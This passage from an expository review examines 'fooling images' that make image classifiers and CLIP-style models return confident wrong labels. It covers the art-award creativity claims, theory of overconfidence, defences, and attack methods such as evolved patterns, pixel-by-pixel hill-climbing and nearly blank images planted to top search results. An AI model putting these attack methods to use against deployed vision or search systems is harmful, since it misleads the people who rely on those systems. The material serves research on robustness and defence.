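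For sounds, the University of Oslo team chose ten classes and evolved each one separately. These runs scored about as well as MAP-Elites on the same classes, although their scores varied widely and their networks were much more complex. The team thought its narrow choice of classes might explain why MAP-Elites did not score higher.

Dean and Cheney (2023), in *Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites*, tested the effect of switching by blocking it. They evolved CPPNs to copy a target picture and scored the copies on 14 measures of image quality. Each cell of their archive used a different handful of the measures. When a new picture could replace only its own parent, the best copies reached a combined score of 1.09. Letting it take over any one cell raised the score to 1.18, and letting it take over any number raised it to 1.19. The gain over no switching was statistically significant,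 which is good evidence that switching can help. But every cell in this experiment scored copies of the same picture, and moving between such cells is probably easier than moving between object classes such as school bus and bagel.

### From pictures to solid objects

Lehman and colleagues extended the Innovation Engine to three-dimensional objects, using CPPNs that compute how much material to put at each point in space. A program drew each object from six angles, turning it by 45 degrees each time, and showed the six views to a classifier trained only on flat photographs. The program then multiplied the six confidences together, so an object had to look right in all six views to score well. An object with 90% confidence in every view scored about 53%, but with one view at 10% instead, it scored about 6%.

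The group also let the background colour evolve. Photographs of fish usually contain water, so the classifier might recognise a fish only against blue. If the background colour had been fixed, the blue might have had to evolve as part of the fish itself.

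## The juried exhibition, the award and the claim of machine creativity

Nguyen and colleagues made a montage of some of their CPPN pictures and entered it in the 40th Annual Juried University of Wyoming Student Exhibition. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports that the montage was among the 35.5% of submissions accepted and the 21.3% of submissions that won an award. The University of Wyoming Art Museum in Laramie showed it with the other accepted works in February and March 2015, more than a year before the solid objects appeared in print.

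This was one work in one exhibition, and the researchers do not name the award. The exhibition gave several kinds of prize, and not all of them depended on the juror, so the name would help show whether this one did.

### How the exhibition chose its winners

Any student at the university could enter. Wyoming Arts Council (2014) mentions computer science and engineering students among past entrants, so a montage from a computing laboratory was not out of place. The call for entries, EntryThingy's *40th Annual Juried University of Wyoming Student Exhibition*, allowed each student to submit up to three works by December 19, 2014.

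The museum invites a juror from another state each year. That year's juror was Kelly Baum, a curator of modern and contemporary art at Princeton University's art museum. According to KOWB 1290's *Last Day to View Student Exhibition at UW Art Museum*, Baum selected the works, chose the award winners and wrote a juror's statement. So the curator who accepted the montage had no obvious stake in the research.

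The award is harder to interpret because university offices and departments also gave awards by buying works for their buildings. Almirall (2015), in *The Annual Juried Student Exhibition gives students real-world experience*, reports that Rachel Clifton, the assistant curator who organised the exhibition, emailed departments that the art was available and began to get replies within minutes. She then walked the interested departments through the show, and the first to ask for a work got it.

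In an earlier year, the College of Health Sciences alone gave purchase awards to six works, according to the Wyoming Arts Council's list of winners. One of the six also won the Juror's Award, and another student's picture won three awards. The montage's award could therefore have been Baum's choice, a cash prize from a sponsor, or a purchase award from an office that wanted a colourful picture for its wall.

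Awards were probably common among the works on display. The wording suggests that the published figures, 35.5% accepted and 21.3% given awards, are both shares of all submissions. If so, about 60% of accepted works won something (21.3 ÷ 35.5 = 0.60). The researchers don't give the underlying counts, but 141 submissions with 50 acceptances and 30 winners would produce both percentages. If the 21.3% is instead a share of accepted works, only about 7.6% of all submissions won an award.

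Figures from another year make the first reading plausible. According to WyoFile's *UW Exhibition Challenges Rewards Art Students Viewers*, the juror of the 42nd exhibition in 2017 chose 57 works by 30 of the 72 students who entered, and students received 38 cash and purchase prizes at the ceremony. Some works won two or three prizes, so probably a bit less than two-thirds of the works won any.

Getting into the exhibition was therefore harder than winning an award once accepted, but acceptance was not rare. A montage of typical quality would have had roughly a one in three chance of acceptance and a one in five chance overall of an award.

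### What a jury's approval is evidence of

Baum's approval is evidence that the pictures are appealing, but it has almost no bearing on whether people can recognise what they are supposed to show. A juror can like a picture without seeing the bagel in it. Anyone who doesn't know the label would not recognise the yellow and black bars as a school bus, but the bars could still work as a design.

It also matters what Baum thought the montage was. The call for entries asked for each work's title, date, size and medium, but the researchers do not report what they wrote in those fields. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes that Lehman and Clune helped to write, describes the entry as a test of whether the images could "pass for quality art". It adds that museum visitors did not know the piece had evolved, but does not mention whether the juror knew.

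If Baum thought a student had designed the montage, its acceptance suggests that it looked good. If Baum knew where it came from, the idea may have counted too, since a curator of contemporary art might find pictures evolved using a classifier interesting for that reason alone. "The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" claims that people valued the evolved works strictly on their own merits, which requires Baum to have thought the montage was a student's design. The visitors' ignorance of its origin doesn't settle the matter, because nobody reported what they thought of the piece.

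A later case is clearer about what the judges knew. Smithsonian Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Art Wins Colorado State Fair* reports that Jason Allen won a blue ribbon at the fair in 2022 with an AI-generated picture, and that both judges later told a local newspaper they had not known about the AI.

The jury may have been partly rewarding the taste of the people who selected the pictures. Nguyen and colleagues ran the CPPN experiment five times with 1,000 classes, which gave them up to 5,000 champions to choose from. Even if only one in a hundred was attractive, they could still have had 50 attractive pictures, plenty for a montage. People also decided which pictures to put together, and Baum judged the montage as a single work.

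The classifier's contribution is especially uncertain, because CPPNs draw regular designs even without one. A montage of good-looking random CPPN pictures might also have won an award. The rules allowed three works per student, so a student could have entered one montage picked by people, one of champions drawn at random, and one of CPPN pictures made without a classifier. One juror's verdict on the three would give some evidence, though weak, about where the appeal came from.

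Other evolved art had the same problem. *How Did Humans Become So Creative?* (2013) describes a system that evolved portraits. Six galleries and museums exhibited them, including the MIT Museum and the High Museum in Atlanta. A typical installation showed 40 to 70 related portraits in the order they had evolved. The paper concedes that human bias influenced the choice of images and that nobody had attempted a proper test of creativity. Most casual viewers nevertheless assumed that a person had made the portraits.

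The anecdote collection also includes a similar case in music. In 1999 a group working with the computer scientist Peter Bentley evolved short dance samples by scoring them on their resemblance to number-one hits. A musician chose which samples to combine, and the tracks were then professionally produced. The group's contract with Universal Music required them to keep the source secret, because the company's chief executive thought nobody would want to buy computer-generated music. Some of the tracks did well in clubs, where the dancers did not know that evolution had produced key parts. As in Wyoming, the audience did like the work, but people had already filtered and arranged it.

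A more informative test would compare many people's responses to generated and human-made works. *CAN* (Elgammal, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments of this sort, using a system that learned from existing art and generated pictures that departed from established styles. Participants could not distinguish its output from work by contemporary artists shown at top art fairs. The Wyoming entry had no such comparison. Still, people can mistake a generated picture for an artist's work even if the system that made it was not creative in any interesting sense.

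### Exploring a space and changing it

The researchers based two rather different claims on the same montage. In the fooling paper's supplement, they use it to test whether "fooling images" can be considered art. In the anecdote collection, they present it as the product of an Innovation Engine and cite the award as evidence of impressive evolved design.

Lehman and colleagues also mention the award as a success, but they limit the creativity claim using cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's distinction between exploratory and transformational creativity. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an existing space of possibilities, while transformational creativity changes the space itself. A composer who writes a good new fugue is exploring, but one who gives up musical keys altogether changes the space in which other composers can work.

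By this standard, the picture-breeding system could explore but not transform. It could produce a new design for a bagel, or replace its best starfish with a mutated school bus. But its measure of what was interesting remained a fixed list of classes, so a picture that suited none of them could not enter the archive, however beautiful it was.

This does little to weaken a modest claim of creativity. Plenty of human art is exploratory, and a student who paints a good landscape in a familiar style is still being creative. The more serious objection is about credit, because people took the photographs, wrote and checked the labels, selected the functions that CPPNs could use and picked the final pictures. Evolution made a real contribution by finding combinations that nobody had planned, but the award is not evidence of how much of the montage's merit came from this.

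Clune accepted part of the objection at the time, telling Vice that the real breakthrough would come from networks that learn without labelled examples. He expected to spend his career improving the idea. Lehman and colleagues point to an existing system, DeLeNoX, as a step in that direction. It uses networks that learn without labels to keep changing the space it searches. This would address the complaint about fixed standards, but someone would still have to judge whether the new space was worth exploring.

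### The installation in Dublin

After Wyoming, the evolved images appeared in galleries, fairs and conventions in several countries, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. The Belgian artist Frederik De Wilde collaborated with Clune and Nguyen on a related installation, which was shown in Dublin and had the same name as the algorithm.

Science Gallery Dublin's *The Innovation Engine* describes a webcam connected to a neural network and a touchscreen for exploring the network. The network analysed the camera's view live, and the screen highlighted the artificial neurons that responded. Visitors could browse the layers while a recorded or synthetic voice explained which layer they were viewing and what was happening in it.

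The gallery presented the work as a study of how machines fail to match the human mind, almost the opposite of the optimistic claim attached to the name in 2015. In its description, the gallery warned that visitors may not recognise many of the images the network appears to recognise, and presented this as a sign of "the limits of machine comprehension". It then linked easily fooled networks to military systems, drones and Tesla's cars.

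So pictures from the same line of research served as an example of machine creativity in one setting and of machine failure in another. The fooling experiments gave the gallery's reading better support in one respect, because they had directly shown that a classifier could confidently label strange images. Neither the installation nor the Wyoming exhibition measured what visitors could recognise.

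### Printed objects and a test with people

Lehman and colleagues came closer to measuring recognition with their evolved three-dimensional objects. Lehman said in Popular Science's *Creative A.I. Dreams Up 3D-Printed Objects* that the motive was that deep learning was good at classification but poorly suited to making new artifacts, whereas natural evolution had produced an enormous variety of them.

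Two long runs tested 2.5 million objects each, and a single run took about three weeks on a gaming laptop. Evolution controlled the background colour, the lighting and the shininess of the material. In shorter comparisons, evolving the background significantly raised confidence, while evolving the lighting did not, so some of the confidence came from the background rather than the object.

Scoring well from six angles was difficult. Only 18.2% of the champions in one long run, and 15.1% in the other, averaged more than 85% confidence across their views. The flat CPPN pictures had reached a median confidence of 88.11%, although with a different classifier. Evolution often stalled on individual dog breeds and on complicated subjects such as a grocery store. Many of the successful objects were roughly round when seen from above, like a goblet, which made it easier for them to look right from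 every side. Others raised the classifier's confidence by including several bananas or matchsticks instead of one.

The group chose five objects to print in coloured sandstone. Many others had parts too thin to print. The five are not a random sample, because the group also wanted colourful objects with interesting features. The researchers then photographed the prints and gave the photographs to the classifier.

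| Printed object | Classifier's first choice | Place of the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Starfish | Starfish | 1st |
| Jellyfish | Conch | 5th |
| Mushroom | Bolete, a kind of wild mushroom | 6th |
| Hammerhead shark | Hammer | 8th |
| Goldfinch | Not reported | Not reported (lorikeet was 5th, hummingbird 9th) |

Only the starfish got the intended label as its top label. Four of the five prints had the intended label in the top eight of 1,000 classes, which a random ordering would achieve only 0.8% of the time for any given print. Lehman and colleagues conclude that key features survived printing. That seems fair, and the mistakes support it, since "hammer" is a sensible label for an object whose main feature is a hammer-shaped head.

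For the test with people, the group recruited 23 participants through a social media post and gave them an online survey of 20 questions. Each question named a class and asked the participant to rank three images by how much they resembled it:

- an evolved object that the classifier had assigned to the named class with more than 95% confidence
- an image with a confidence as close as possible to 20% for the named class, where an even spread over 1,000 classes would give 0.1%
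- a distractor, which was an evolved object that the classifier had confidently assigned to some other class

The participants ranked both the high-confidence and the moderate-confidence images significantly above the distractors. Across all participants, the distractor was not the favourite in any of the 20 questions. If each favourite had been chosen at random from the three images, this would have happened in only about one in 3,300 surveys. The participants clearly saw some connection between the objects and their labels.

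Lehman and colleagues describe this as a link between the classifier's confidence and human recognition. There is good evidence that people find an object made for the right class more recognisable than one made for the wrong class. The evidence is weaker that objects become more recognisable as confidence rises from 20% to 95%, because the significant differences they report are between the distractors and each of the 20% and 95% groups, not between those two groups.

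The questions were also easier than recognizing an image without a label, because participants knew the name and only had to choose the closest of three images. If the class was banana and the distractor was a blue bubble, they would easily choose a plain yellow curve, even if nobody would have called it a banana unprompted. Later forced-choice tests with flat pictures have a similar problem.

The group also drew the questions from classes where evolution produced high-confidence objects, so the result does not apply to the many classes where evolution stalled. Even with these limits, the survey is better evidence about recognition than the Wyoming award, because its participants had to compare the objects with their intended subjects.

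## Why the classifier was so confident, and attempts to cure it

The survey participants could match evolved objects to class names, presumably because the objects had some of the right features. Nguyen and colleagues explained AlexNet's confidence in flat pictures in much the same way. They said a picture could score highly with only the features that distinguish a class from others, such as the red stitching on a baseball.

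### Parts without the whole

AlexNet may not have needed to learn more than the red stitching on white to identify baseballs during training. If that pattern appeared in photographs of baseballs and almost nowhere else in ImageNet, a network could label baseballs correctly from the stitching alone.

Many of the evolved pictures repeat one motif. This could be a side effect of CPPNs, which tend to produce repetition, or the repetition could itself raise the score. To find out, the researchers removed some of the copies by hand and showed AlexNet the edited pictures. In many cases its confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. They took this as a sign that the network had learned small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects. Real remote controls don't have endless rows of buttons, so a network that had learned their structure should have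 become less confident as the rows multiplied.

That reading is reasonable, but the test was small. The researchers gave examples rather than an average over many pictures, and most of the confidence remained after the editing. The scoring may also have favoured repetition, because AlexNet's score was an average over ten crops. A picture with spare copies of its motif would be less likely to lose the motif entirely at the edge of a crop.

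Geirhos and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using pictures in which shape and texture disagree, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People mostly classified these pictures by shape, while standard ImageNet networks mostly classified them by texture. When the team trained a network on photographs repainted in the styles of many paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, it relied much more on shape. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training pictures, not from the design of this type of network.

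A year later, Brendel and Bethge showed that a network can classify photographs without using the overall shape of objects. The BagNets in their paper, *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019), score small patches of a photograph separately and add up the results, ignoring where each patch was. With patches of only 17 by 17 pixels, a BagNet was about as accurate as AlexNet. This doesn't prove that AlexNet worked the same way. But in a network that adds up local evidence, a second row of buttons counts as more evidence for "remote control", which fits the result of the repetition test.

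Newer models make more human-like mistakes. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) compared the errors of many models with those of people on 17 sets of images, including pictures with conflicting shape and texture. Imagen, an image generator that the researchers used as a classifier, matched people most closely, overtaking ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer. But Imagen still agreed with people substantially less than people agreed with each other.

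### Confidence far from any photograph

Discriminative features explain the stripes, but they explain the static less well because it has few visible features. Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis was a more general one about what a classifier calculates.

AlexNet estimates p(*y*|*x*), the probability of a label *y* given a picture *x*. It has no estimate of p(*x*), the probability of coming across such a picture in the first place. A generative model learns the joint probability p(*x*, *y*) of a picture and a label occurring together, and both of the other quantities follow from it:

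p(*x*) = the sum of p(*x*, *y*) over all labels

p(*y*|*x*) = p(*x*, *y*) ÷ p(*x*)

Suppose there are only two classes, school bus and bagel, and take some invented numbers:

| Picture | p(*x*, bus) | p(*x*, bagel) | p(*x*) | p(bus given *x*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a bus | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻³ | 99.9% |
| Yellow and black bars | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁵ | about 10⁻¹² | 99.9% |

The bars are a billion times less likely to occur than the photograph, but dividing by p(*x*) cancels out this difference, so both pictures come out as 99.9% school bus. A generative model could use the tiny p(*x*) of the bars to discount that answer, but AlexNet produces only the class probability in the last column.

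A classifier divides the space of all possible pictures into 1,000 regions, one per class, and real photographs of buses fill only a tiny part of the bus region. An evolved picture can lie deep inside that region, far from any other class, without being close to any real photograph.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a version of this for a common family of networks. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The proof follows a picture as someone multiplies all its pixel values by a growing factor α:

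1. A ReLU network cuts the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Inside each region, every class score is a straight-line function of the pixel values.
2. As α grows, the picture moves outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. There are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually reach one that it never leaves.
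3. In that last region, each class score equals α times a slope, plus a constant. Unless two classes tie for the steepest slope, the leader's gap over every other class grows without limit.
4. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so the leader's confidence approaches 100%.

The toy classifier with scores of 2, 1 and 0 shows how fast this happens if the constants are zero. It starts with 66.5% confidence in the first class. Multiplying the picture's numbers by 5 gives scores of 10, 5 and 0 and a confidence of 99.3%. Multiplying them by 10 gives scores of 20, 10 and 0 and a confidence of 99.995%, although the picture is no more like the object than before.

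The theorem needs one mild condition, that no two classes have identical slopes for every pixel in that last region. Dividing all the scores by a constant before softmax, a standard way to make a network less overconfident, doesn't fix the problem, because a larger α still produces the same confidence.

But pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. To test what happens within the permitted range, they took four networks trained on collections of small images and multiplied random noise by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for the network trained on digits and between 8.1 and 28.1 for the other three. They then forced the values back into the permitted range. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting pictures still got more than 95% confidence.

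Some of these pictures must have been almost white with a few darker specks. Multiplying evenly spread noise by 28.1 pushes about 96% of the values past the maximum, and those values are then cut back to it. Limiting brightness did not protect the four small networks tested, but this is an experimental result and not part of the proof.

Classifiers don't have to behave this way. Hein and colleagues also proved that an older design, which scores a picture by its distance from stored training examples, approaches an even spread of confidence across the classes as the picture gets farther from all of those examples. They called getting a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks an important open problem.

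### Patterns that work on more than one network

If evolved pictures only exploited accidents in how one network divides images into classes, we wouldn't expect a second network to give them the same labels. Nguyen and colleagues trained two AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights, evolved 1,000 CPPN pictures with each, and tested each network on the other's pictures. They did the same with two LeNets, and then with AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a more accurate network with a different design.

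| Evolved with | Shown to | Same top label | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AlexNet | The other AlexNet (mean of both directions) | 64.4% | 0.1% |
| GoogLeNet | AlexNet | 20.7% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet | GoogLeNet | 17.3% | 0.1% |
| One LeNet | The other LeNet (mean of both directions) | 46.0% | 10% |

These rates are far above chance, so the networks must have learned many of the same features. For the digits 9, 6 and 2, separate runs of evolution produced similar designs, which worked on both LeNets.

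Extreme confidence transferred much less often than the label did. Both AlexNets gave the same label with at least 99% confidence to only 6.1% of the pictures. When the two agreed, the network used during evolution was more confident 96.6% of the time. A typical evolved picture therefore seems to combine a feature that other networks also respond to with some fine-tuning to the network used to evolve it.

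Transfer suggests a possible defence, which is to average the outputs of several networks. The researchers evolved pictures against GoogLeNet and two similar versions of AlexNet together. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had a picture with an average confidence of at least 90%, which requires at least 70% from each network. The median across all classes was 65.2%, compared with 88.11% for a single AlexNet after 5,000 generations. Averaging made the networks harder to fool but did not protect them, and three networks that differed more from each other might have done better.

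### Retraining on the fooling images

The most obvious cure is to include fooling images in the training data. Nguyen and colleagues added them as an extra class, trained a new network on the enlarged dataset, and then evolved new images to fool that network.

Retraining on fooling images did not work for digits. In a chain of fifteen networks, each one after the first trained on pictures that had fooled its predecessors. By the end, about a quarter of the training images were fooling images. The median confidence in newly evolved pictures fell to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but it recovered both times and was 99.15% for the last. Confidence spread evenly over the eleven classes would be about 9% for each.

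For ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The new network trained on 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the number of photographs in an ordinary class, and was as accurate as before on real photographs. The researchers suggest that CPPN pictures are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits, which are a few strokes on a plain background.

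They then gave the retrained network 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder. It put 45 of them (64%) in the fooling class, although none of its training pictures had been bred by people. The network had learned what CPPN pictures look like in general. This is useful for blocking CPPN pictures, but it isn't the same as detecting that a picture doesn't show a school bus. If a Picbreeder picture looks like a butterfly, a viewer would consider it a mistake to put it in the fooling class.

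Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the original attacks on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They used the original amount of searching first, then more. The table gives the number of pictures tested per class and the median confidence. Confidence spread evenly across all classes would be 0.1% for each.

| Network | CPPN, 2,000 | CPPN, 50,000 | Static, 8,000 | Static, 50,000 |
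|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% | 99.15% | 25.89% | 99.91% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 81.82% | 28.67% | 79.51% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% | 92.41% | 95.08% | 99.49% |

The AlexNet results with the original budgets are close to those from 2014. The last column shows that static seemed fairly ineffective against AlexNet in the earlier experiment only because the search was short. Newer designs did not fix the problem. ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool with these two methods, but the transformer was easier to fool with static than AlexNet had been.

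The group's own method, also called SPOOF, is simpler than either. It starts with a black square, changes one colour value of one random pixel, keeps the change if the target's confidence rises, and repeats this 50,000 times. The resulting pictures had less than 4% of their pixels changed and looked nothing like a bus, but median confidence reached 96.85% for AlexNet, 98.02% for ResNet-50 and 99.61% for ViT-B/16.

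Gupta and colleagues also retrained the three networks with a fooling class, but their results look much worse than those from 2014. For CPPN pictures, the median fell only from 90.8% to 84.0% for AlexNet and from 79.5% to 75.4% for ViT-B/16, and it rose from 51.6% to 60.1% for ResNet-50. Retraining clearly succeeded only for ResNet-50 against static, where the median fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. SPOOF still reached medians above 97% on all three networks when it had three times as many attempts. The paper concludes that retraining gives "no meaningful resilience".

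That conclusion is too broad, because the group retrained only the last layer of each network and froze the rest. If the frozen layers respond to a striped picture much as they do to a bus, a new last layer has little information for telling them apart. The 2014 experiment trained every layer and produced a much larger improvement. That improvement may not have survived a longer search, though, because evolution ran for only 5,000 generations against the retrained network, and longer searches raised the scores against every network in the 2025 tests.

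### Teaching a network to be unsure

Hein and colleagues trained networks to spread their confidence evenly over the existing classes when the input was noise, instead of adding a class. In a stronger version, related to robust training, a program first adjusted each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, then trained the network to spread its confidence evenly on the adjusted image. The results below are for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, so an even spread gives each class 10%.

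| Training | Mean confidence on noise | On noise adjusted to raise confidence | On photographs of house numbers | On photographs from 100 other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.5% | 100% | 80.0% | 76.4% |
| With noise | 10.0% | 98.5% | 32.7% | 76.1% |
| With adjusted noise | 10.0% | 11.2% | 26.3% | 76.4% |

Training with plain noise left the network almost certain about adjusted noise. The stronger version fixed that too, and the error rate on the network's own ten classes stayed about the same. Both versions also made the network much less sure about house numbers, but not about photographs from the 100 other classes, which look more like the ones it trained on. As with the Picbreeder pictures, the network learned to deal with certain kinds of picture. The results varied between networks, and one trained on house numbers became less sure about every set of unfamiliar photographs.

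The stronger training also left the house-number network overconfident on noise that the researchers had scaled up and then cut back to the permitted range. The network still gave half of these pictures more than 95% confidence, down from 99.9%.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) brought back the extra class in a different form. It proves that a suitably designed extra class stops confidence from rising towards 100% as inputs move away from the training data. In a ReLU network, the extra class eventually dominates the original ones. This addresses the problem described by the theorem about unlimited inputs, but such a network might still give high confidence to yellow and black bars, because their pixel values are ordinary.

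### The forecast about generative models

Nguyen and colleagues predicted that generative models would be harder to fool, since a fooling image should have a low p(*x*). They could not test this because the generative models of 2014 could not handle images as large and varied as ImageNet's.

Researchers soon found evidence against the simplest form of the prediction. As Hein and colleagues noted, generative models could give very high probabilities to pictures unlike anything in their training. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick and colleagues trained several kinds of generative model on small photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses. The models then gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of photograph they had trained on, so a rule that rejected pictures with a low p(*x*) would have let the house numbers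 through.

Results from Imagen, an image generator that was never trained as a classifier, are more favorable to the forecast. To classify a picture with a generator of this kind, researchers add noise to the picture and test which class name best helps the generator remove it. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* reports that on pictures with conflicting shape and texture, ordinary classifiers made errors similar to one another's, while the generative classifiers' errors were more like people's.

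A model that has learned to draw whole objects seems to judge pictures a bit more as people do. This is indirect evidence about fooling images, because making similar errors to people on altered photographs doesn't guarantee that a model will resist a picture evolved over thousands of generations. Picking the best class name also discards p(*x*) again, so even if every name fits the yellow and black bars badly, the model will still choose one.

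### One picture that beats a thousand photographs

Many later systems have no fixed list of classes. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a caption. A search engine can then rank pictures by how closely their numbers match those of a search phrase, measured by cosine similarity. The score is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for an unrelated pair, but in practice even a good match scores only about 0.3.

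CLIP's similarity scores are not confidences and don't have to add up to 100%, so a picture can match any number of captions. AlexNet could give more than 50% to only one class at a time.

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for single pictures that match many captions at once. They made three, each aimed at the same 25 ImageNet class names, and compared them with real photographs of those classes. Depending on the method, the picture scored higher than 97.9% to 99.9% of the photographs. It also scored higher than 74% to 89% of photographs in the 975 classes it was not aimed at. One method started from an ordinary photograph and kept its content visible, so a fooling picture doesn't have to look like noise.

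The researchers link the weakness to a gap in CLIP's training. CLIP keeps pictures and captions in separate areas, so no photograph fully matches its own caption, which leaves room for an artificial picture to match it better. Shifting the two areas towards each other reduced the existing pictures' success from about 98% or more to between 1.3% and 3.2%. But new pictures made against the shifted model still beat 39% to 63% of the photographs. Two newer models of the same general kind, BLIP and SigLIP, were also vulnerable.

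They also trained a detector that distinguished one type of fooling picture from ordinary photographs with 99% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The test pictures were made by the same method as the training pictures, so the detector, like the 1,001st class, may have learned only the style of that method.

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, adapted the one-pixel-at-a-time method to such systems. For CLIP, they started with a white square and changed about 0.3% of its colour values on average. The resulting images had a mean similarity of 0.33 to their target captions, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the same classes. The target was the best match among 1,000 captions for 94.1% of the altered images, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. When the same number of changes were made at random, the match rate stayed near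 chance.

The method also worked on DINOv3, a model trained only on pictures, with no text, though less decisively. The nearly blank pictures had a higher median similarity than real photographs (0.64 against 0.61) but a lower mean (0.54 against 0.58).

Nguyen and colleagues warned in 2014 that hidden background patterns might mislead an image search engine. The 2026 experiment came close to demonstrating this. The researchers added 1,000 nearly blank pictures, one for each class, to a collection of 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and searched for each class by name. The nearly blank picture for the class came first in 32.1% of the searches.

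An attack like this is fragile, however. Compressing, cropping, blurring or resizing the nearly blank pictures weakened it, and the pictures transferred poorly even between two versions of CLIP. By contrast, the CPPN pictures from 2014 kept their label on a second AlexNet about two-thirds of the time. The models and measures differ too much for a strict comparison, but designs with visible features seem to exploit something that networks share, while specks on a white square seem to exploit one network's peculiarities.

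When Gupta and colleagues gradually faded a nearly blank picture into a real photograph of the target, the similarity often dropped sharply before it recovered. This suggests that the nearly blank picture was not a faint version of the photograph. If it had been, adding more of the photograph should have raised the similarity throughout.

### Models that can answer "unknown"

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and replies in words. Unlike AlexNet, it can therefore answer that a picture shows nothing recognisable.

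In one example from the 2026 paper, a search system for medical images ranked a nearly blank picture above 500 real chest X-rays. The researchers gave the picture to a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and asked whether it was a lung X-ray. The model correctly answered that it was a black image with no diagnostic content, but the real X-ray never reached the model, so the person asking would still have had no answer. This was a single case, and the wording of the question made it easy for the model to object.

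The wording of a request strongly affects whether a model will decline to classify an unclear image. In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2025) asked several models to sort very noisy photographs into ten classes. Older and smaller models tended to guess, while larger ones often declined without being told they could. When the researchers added a sentence allowing the answer "unknown", the models rejected more of the noisy pictures and were more accurate on the rest. A small model also called a random line drawing a normal heart trace, but rejected it when told it could. Permission did not help much with specialised pictures such as galaxies, because the models lacked the knowledge to recognise that a picture was ambiguous.

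*Seeing without Looking* (2026) gave seven models an explicit "unknown" option and degraded the pictures, with less encouraging results. Under heavy noise, Qwen3-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma-12B 78%, but Molmo-7B chose it only 16% of the time and the other four 3% or less. When there was no picture at all, six of the seven never chose it. Qwen3-8B never chose it under heavy noise either, although a Qwen3 model of the same size had recognised the blank X-ray when asked about it directly. This suggests that a model able to notice an empty picture won't necessarily say so in a multiple-choice test.

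Noise is also an easier test than a fooling image, because no one has tuned it to make the model give a particular answer. The rates above measure resistance to noise, and resistance to fooling images could well be lower.

Researchers have since come across something like fooling images without looking for them. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder with a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in place of the human breeders. They gave the model up to 1,000 different personalities to imitate a varied crowd. In the runs with many personalities, 10% to 20% of the published pictures were dense, mostly grey patterns that the researchers could not interpret, while other runs had almost none. They compared these patterns to the fooling images of 2014.

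The comparison is still a guess, since some of the personalities may have favored busy textures. But the patterns did affect the results. The archive with 1,000 personalities scored 0.734 for variety of meaning, slightly above the human Picbreeder's 0.730. That score depended on captions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model that had bred the pictures. Earle and colleagues suggest having a model caption each grey pattern several times to check whether it identifies the same thing each time.

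## How gradient methods moved from static to pictures of objects

An evolutionary algorithm has to test each random change to find out whether it helps. Gradient ascent calculates which changes to a picture will raise a class score and makes them all at once. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a third set of fooling images, in addition to the evolved static and the CPPN designs. Most of the images in this set were unrecognisable too.

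Other researchers wanted pictures that people could recognise, and over the next decade they got much better at producing them by adding constraints. These constraints make the results harder to interpret, because a volcano in the picture could have come from the classifier or from the constraints.

### One step of gradient ascent

The gradient of a class score is a list with one number for every colour value in the picture. Each number is the rate at which the score would rise if that value alone went up. Gradient ascent uses these numbers to adjust the picture while keeping the network's weights fixed, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights.

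Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to an ImageNet classifier. They looked for the picture that maximises

class score − λ × (sum of the squared pixel values)

A pixel value of zero here means the value in the average training photograph, so the second term penalises extreme colours, and λ sets how heavily. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the general rule for each step:

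new picture = old picture + ε₁ × (gradient of the score) − ε₂ × (gradient of the penalty)

The two ε's are step sizes. For example, in a picture with two pixels, *p* and *q*, both at 0.5, the score for "bagel" might be 2*p* − *q* and the penalty half of *p*² + *q*². The gradient of the score is then 2 for *p* and −1 for *q*, and the gradient of the penalty is 0.5 for each. Subtracting gives 1.5 and −1.5. With both step sizes at 0.1, *p* rises to 0.65 and *q* falls to 0.35, and the score goes from 0.5 to 0.95.

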